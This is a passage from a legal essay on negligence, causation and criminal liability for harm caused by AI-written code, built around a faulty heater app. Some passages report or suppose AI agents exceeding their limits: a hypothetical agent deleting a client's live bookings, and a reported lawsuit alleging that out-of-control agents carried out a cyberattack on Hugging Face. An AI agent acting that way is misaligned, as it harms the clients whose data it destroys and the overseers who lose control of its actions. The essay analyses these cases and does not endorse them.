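Whether the employee was careless depends on what checking a reasonable developer would have done. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk, while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner had to take a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

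*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution makes the accident less likely without ruling it out, *P* is the reduction in the probability.

To apply this to the heater app, suppose that a programmer's time costs 80 euros an hour and that unread code has a 2% chance of burning a guest, which reading would cut to 0.5%. Nobody has measured the real figures. Reading the code takes 20 hours, so it costs 1,600 euros. It lowers the expected harm from 4,000 euros (2% of 200,000 euros) to 1,000 euros. Reading therefore prevents 3,000 euros of expected harm for 1,600 euros, and skipping it is careless.

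The same reduction in the chance of losing the client's bookings, which are worth 30,000 euros, prevents only 450 euros of expected harm. A firm whose program handled only bookings could reasonably leave the code unread. But if one reading would protect both the guest and the bookings, the firm must add the two benefits.

The case for reading the code also depends on what cheaper precautions are available. Suppose the firm could instead pay about 100 euros for an AI review that cuts either risk from 2% to 0.8%, and that reading the code after that review would cut it to 0.3%. These percentages are also assumptions.

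| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented: burns | Expected harm prevented: bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code, with no other check | 1,600 euros | 3,000 euros | 450 euros |
| AI review, with no other check | 100 euros | 2,400 euros | 360 euros |
| Reading the code after an AI review | 1,600 euros | 1,000 euros | 150 euros |

On these numbers, the AI review is worth buying even for the bookings. Once the firm has it, reading all 6,000 lines is no longer worth the cost, even for the heaters. Hand's test therefore doesn't require a developer to read code if something cheaper works nearly as well. But the employee neither read the code nor used the AI review, and didn't spend a minute trying the app on a phone set to Fahrenheit.

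Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, because two honest experts could easily disagree by enough to change the result. For example, if reading cut the chance of a burn from 1% to 0.5% instead, it would prevent only 1,000 euros of harm, and the employee's omission would look reasonable.

Some people also object to weighing a stranger's burns against a programmer's wages. English judges consider the same factors without a formula, and some have been less willing to consider the cost of precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground struck a woman in the road. The club was not negligent, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. But Lord Reid added that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. On his view, a firm that can't afford to check heater software properly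 should not sell it.

Some people will be injured even if everyone complies perfectly with Hand's test. If a thousand firms each read the code of an app like this one, about five guests would suffer burns, and none of them could win a negligence claim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. It is inadequate for those five guests, which is the best argument for strict product liability.

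### Whether checking would have prevented the burns

The guest must also show that the burns would probably not have happened if the employee had been careful. Under the assumptions above, reading the code prevents three out of four burns, so it would probably have prevented this one, and the guest can recover full damages.

If reading the code would have caught only two in five such faults, the guest would get nothing on this basis, rather than 40% of the damages. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a cancer diagnosis and reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

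Lack of control is a defence in negligence. A firm that checked nothing can still escape liability by proving that no reasonable check would have found the fault. This follows from the principle that people pay only for harm their carelessness caused, though the guest may resent that the firm benefits from its bug being hard to find. The defence won't help the heater firm much, because testing with a phone on American settings would have revealed the fault.

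The opacity of AI models makes little difference. An expert can point to the faulty line and explain how a test would have exposed it without knowing why the agent confused Fahrenheit with Celsius. HSF Kramer reports the Taskforce's view that in many cases neither an AI's autonomy nor its other features will matter to causation.

Causation matters more when an agent acts on a live system. If the agent deleted the client's bookings, the client might have to show that a clearer instruction or a tighter permission would have stopped it, even though the agent might behave differently each time. A&O Shearman notes that experts could run simulations with different instructions. If the firm failed to keep the relevant records, the court could draw inferences in the client's favour. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* adds that a court might shift the burden of proof on particular facts.

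Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the agent's logs, their own instructions and the test results. In May, lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2026) gave similar advice about data breaches, saying that to show its security was reasonable, a company may have to document how it used AI coding tools. Records can hurt a developer if they show that nobody reviewed the agent's work.

Finally, the firm might argue that the agent's independent behaviour broke the chain of causation, as a freak storm can. The Taskforce thought courts would be slow to accept this argument for AI systems that learn new behaviour, because policy favours holding a person liable when someone has been harmed. The argument is even weaker for the heater app, because the employee decided to deliver it after the agent had finished its work.

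### Purely financial loss

Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. This restriction affects a claim for the client's lost bookings but not one for the burns.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how English negligence law limits recovery for financial loss. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. It could not recover £1,767 of profit on four more batches that it would have melted if the power had stayed on. Although the same carelessness caused all three losses, the factory recovered only the first two because they were connected to damaged property.

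The usual justification for the rule is that financial losses spread too far. If the app deletes a week's bookings, the client loses rent, but the cleaner also loses wages, the taxi driver loses fares and the restaurant next door loses customers. A programmer who was liable to all of them could be ruined by one bad command, even though none of them had dealt with the programmer. The rule prevents this, but it leaves some innocent people with real losses.

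English law makes an exception when there is a "special relationship", in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. According to Bristows, the Taskforce expects the exception to matter mainly for professional services and for statements by an AI such as a chatbot. The client might qualify because it hired the firm for its skill, but the cleaner and the taxi driver would not.

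American states have their own versions of the economic loss rule, and many limit a disappointed customer to a claim in contract. German law reaches a similar result because its main negligence provision, section 823 of the Civil Code, protects life, health, property and similar rights but not wealth as such. French law has no general bar of this kind. The law in several countries is unsettled on whether deleting data damages property, and a client who could establish that it does might avoid the rule.

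This matters less than it seems for the client in the heater case, which can sue under its contract, but it matters a good deal to people who have no contract to sue under.

### The professional standard

English courts judge people with a special skill by the standards of others who have it. The rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else.

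*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. In *The evolving standard*, Vandercruyssen and Drawbell treat the two cases as the starting point for professionals who use AI.

*Bolam* protects someone only if they follow the whole of an accepted practice. A developer who delivered unread code might try to rely on it by citing Robert C. Martin, who doesn't read his agents' code, and StrongDM, whose team forbids reading it. A court would respect both reputations, but Martin surrounds his agents with tests and measurements, and StrongDM spends heavily on simulations. The employee in the heater case saved time by not reading the code, as Martin and StrongDM do, but left out the checks that make their practice defensible.

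It would not help a developer to show that everybody else is equally careless. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study which found that verification has not kept pace. That shows what teams do, but the *Bolam* test depends on what responsible professionals accept as proper, and many of these teams would probably admit that they ought to check more. Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

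The standard also depends on the kind of work someone takes on. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a new handle to his back door, and a man delivering fish fell when it came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal asked what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done with such a small job, and found that the householder had met that standard. Someone with no training who has an agent build a booking form for a village club is in much the same position. Someone who has it build heater controls is attempting an electrician's job, and would not be excused for not knowing how to program.

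### The Taskforce on using AI and failing to use it

The Taskforce thinks courts will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes its view that the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the Taskforce still expects professionals in general to investigate an AI system before using it for client work, make sure it has been tested enough, and be able to explain to the client in broad terms how it works. The Taskforce also thinks courts will probably find professionals negligent if they don't oversee what the AI produces.

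Under the draft, what oversight requires depends on the context, so it may not always include reading the code. A good set of independent tests is a form of oversight, and a much better one than the agent's own tests.

According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce also accepted that an AI's autonomy can make its output difficult to monitor. It predicted that courts would sometimes limit how much checking they can reasonably expect, and in other cases decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. So a developer who argues that nobody could have checked the agent's work may have to justify giving it the work.

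Telling the client about the AI may be part of the duty, but it doesn't excuse poor work. It would be even less of an excuse toward the guest, who was never told.

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't suggest an AI tool to a client with huge numbers of documents. A&O Shearman notes that this surprised some people, since the choice of tool might seem to be a matter for the professional's judgement.

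For developers, the obvious equivalent is AI code review. It costs little and finds many faults that people miss, so a firm that skips it for safety-critical code may soon struggle to find an expert to defend that choice. A programmer who wrote the heater app by hand and refused on principle to let an AI check it could also be negligent.

Professional guidance normally helps courts judge negligence. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out that falling short of it may suggest negligence, but that following it is not a complete defence. Regulators issue such guidance for doctors and solicitors, but programmers get theirs mostly from blog posts.

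### Software malpractice in the United States

American courts have been reluctant to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company that had bought a disappointing computer system asked a federal court in New Jersey to recognise "computer malpractice". The judge declined, reasoning that an activity does not carry greater liability merely because it is technically complex and important to business. Another judge in the same court took a similar view in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992).

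One exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held the consultants Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard after they chose an unsuitable computer system for a client. The firm's own guidelines helped show what that standard was.

The usual reason for refusing is that programming lacks the marks of a profession, such as compulsory licences and a body that can bar people from practising. Attempts to introduce them have not gone well. The organisation that sets American engineering exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

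A programmer who injures someone can still be liable for ordinary negligence, so none of this would protect the heater firm from the guest's claim. Professional status matters more for financial loss, because some states relax the economic loss rule for claims against professionals. A client who loses money through bad legal advice can often sue for malpractice as well as under the contract. If the loss comes from bad code, the client can usually sue only under the contract, which may cap the developer's liability.

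The lack of a malpractice rule for software developers is getting harder to justify as software takes over more of what professionals do. But such a rule would need an accepted standard of practice to judge developers against, and they currently disagree even about whether to read AI-written code.

### Lawyers who sign AI-written filings

Courts have had no such trouble holding lawyers responsible for AI-written work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it invented several cases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases after the other side questioned them.

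LoDuca had neither written the filing nor used the chatbot, but he was responsible because, under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Penalties have since become heavier. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, after three filings with inaccurate and fictitious citations.

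In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), a tax tribunal said that the human who relies on AI is responsible for its accuracy. In one of the two cases that the English High Court heard together in *Ayinde* (2025), a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred him to his regulator but did not think he was in contempt, because he had not known that the citations were false. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report that the Taskforce takes the same approach, under which a barrister who files invented authorities breaches the duty of care and may also be in contempt.

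These cases are good evidence that judges won't accept "the AI wrote it" from someone who put their name to the work, but weaker evidence about how much checking a developer owes. By law, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made an inquiry, whereas a kernel contributor's sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin concerns only the right to submit the code. A lawyer can also find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Judges might be more forgiving if verifying a citation took 20 hours of reading. The lawyers' failure to check is better compared with the employee's failure to run one-minute checks.

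The lawyers also faced penalties for misleading a court. To get compensation, a client who lost a case because of invented citations would still have to sue for negligence and prove that the case would have been won with a better filing.

### California's AB 316

California has codified the judges' attitude. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". "Used" is broad enough to include a firm that has a coding agent write its app.

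The section does not stop a defendant from raising other defences, offering evidence about causation or foreseeability, or pointing to the fault of others. For the heater firm, it would probably work like this:

| What the firm argues | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent made the mistake by itself, so the firm isn't liable | Barred |
| A careful reviewer would probably have missed the mistake too | Allowed |
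| Nobody could have foreseen that the app might injure someone | Allowed, though hard to believe |
| The client ignored an urgent correction | Allowed |
| The tool maker knew about the weakness and kept quiet | Allowed |

The defences were preserved in response to industry concerns. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the June 2025 version of the bill, which contained the prohibition without any exceptions. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim, but worried that courts would exclude all evidence about the AI, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties. The committee's staff replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The Senate nevertheless amended the bill, and the final text lists the same three subjects. According to Children's Advocacy Institute's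 *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, the amendments removed the opposition and the legislature approved the bill unanimously.

No defendant seems to have won with the barred defence. The committee's staff knew of no successful example and described only one attempt, by Air Canada. They took it from a news report that wrongly presented the phrase "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words. The legislature's ban is still useful if it saves victims from years of argument about the defence, which was one of the sponsor's reasons for it.

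As Baker Botts emphasises, AB 316 does not create strict liability. The guest would still have to prove every element of the claim. Suppose the heater firm had read the code, run independent tests on a dozen phones and still missed the fault. It could not blame the agent, but it could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. The sponsor's letter compares AI to a dog whose negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. California is stricter with actual dog owners, who must pay for bites even if they were not negligent.

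The barred argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones in practice. "The agent acted on its own" is not a defence, but "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do" may be, and the same testimony could support both. A judge might have to tell the jury to consider that testimony only when deciding whether the defendant was careless.

No reported judgment appears to have applied the section yet, but two lawsuits against AI companies could lead a court to do so. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI in California over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew the agents that carried out the attack were out of control. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations asked a San Francisco court for an order against five AI companies.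 Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know there is no reliable way to control their systems.

The plaintiffs treat lack of control as a fault. This makes good sense in negligence, because someone who knows they can't control a dangerous thing has more reason to restrain it, test it or leave it alone.

### The missing precedent

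As of early December 2026, no court in any country appears to have published a judgment on who is liable for harm caused by defective AI-written code. Some disputes have probably ended in private settlements, and a minor court may have decided one without anybody noticing.

In the nearest decisions, none of which concern AI-written code, lawyers have answered for false citations and companies for their chatbots. Mealey's (2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court lifted an order against the AI company Perplexity, holding that when its shopping assistant visits Amazon's website, the user, not the company, accesses the site. The judges noted the limits of their ruling, which was about access rather than damage. But a tool maker would no doubt want to argue that the same reasoning applies to a developer whose agent deletes a database.

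On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and sued, claiming that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue its claim for gross negligence, without deciding whether it was true. If Delta's account is right, CrowdStrike's fault was delivering an update that nobody had tested properly, and the fault would be the same if an AI agent had written it.

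The shortage of precedents predates AI-written code. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, and the resulting lawsuits settled before trial. Software companies have good reasons to settle strong claims, and their contracts discourage many weaker ones. Meanwhile, lawyers are advising clients under existing law. McDonald Hopkins' *Vibe coding, Real liability*, for example, warns businesses that they remain responsible for protecting the personal information they collect, whoever or whatever wrote the application.

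### Criminal fault

In March 2026, some months before he defended releasing unread code, Mark Seemann predicted in ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* that programmers would be made scapegoats if AI-written software killed people or lost millions. He expected AI companies to say that they never meant anyone to use their AI unsupervised, and managers to say that they paid the programmer to understand the technology. He warned programmers that they could go to prison.

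His example was James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016, and in 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000.

Liang's case shows that an employee can go to prison for software that served the company's interests. But Liang knew what the software did and that Volkswagen was hiding it from the regulators. The employee in the heater case didn't know about the fault and wasn't deceiving anyone. Seemann acknowledges that Liang's case didn't involve AI, but it matters more that the case didn't involve carelessness.

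Serious crimes usually require knowledge, intention or recklessness. In English law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many American states, similarly requires someone to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Failing to think about the risk is not enough. An employee who sincerely believed that the agent's tests were adequate might be negligent without being reckless, but one who delivered the code despite thinking it could burn someone would be much more likely to be found reckless.

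The case of Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber safety driver, supports Seemann's argument better than Liang's case does. After the test car she was supervising killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge her. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had not intended any harm, and the software had failed first. Her case is very close to the scapegoating Seemann fears, although her job was to watch the road at that moment, and a programmer's duties are rarely so clear.

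If the guest had died, an English prosecutor might consider gross negligence manslaughter, which doesn't require awareness of the risk. The negligence must be bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal, and there must have been a serious and obvious risk of death. *R v Rose* (2017) is especially relevant to unread code. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. A jury convicted her, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had to judge the risk by what she knew at the time, not by what she would have known if she had examined him properly.

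For software, this means a prosecutor could not rely on what the employee would have discovered by reading the code. The result seems perverse, since it can give more protection to someone who never read the code than to someone who read it and misunderstood it. But some risks are obvious without reading the code. Anyone who delivers unread, untested software for a radiotherapy machine knows enough to realise that it could kill a patient.

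Some offences require no guilty state of mind. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a British employer commits a crime if it runs its business in a way that exposes people it doesn't employ to safety risks, unless it proves that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent this. A prosecutor could try to use the Act against a firm that sold untested heater controls. The usual penalty for a company is a fine.

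Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. Such a law could apply to software developers as well as tool makers, depending on how it defines a user.

An employee worried about prosecution should think carefully about what to do after warning the manager. A message such as "Nobody has read this, and it controls heaters" helps in a dispute with the employer and makes the manager aware of the risk, but it also proves that the employee was aware of it. If the manager replies "ship it anyway" and the employee ships the code, the employee can no longer claim not to have thought about the danger.
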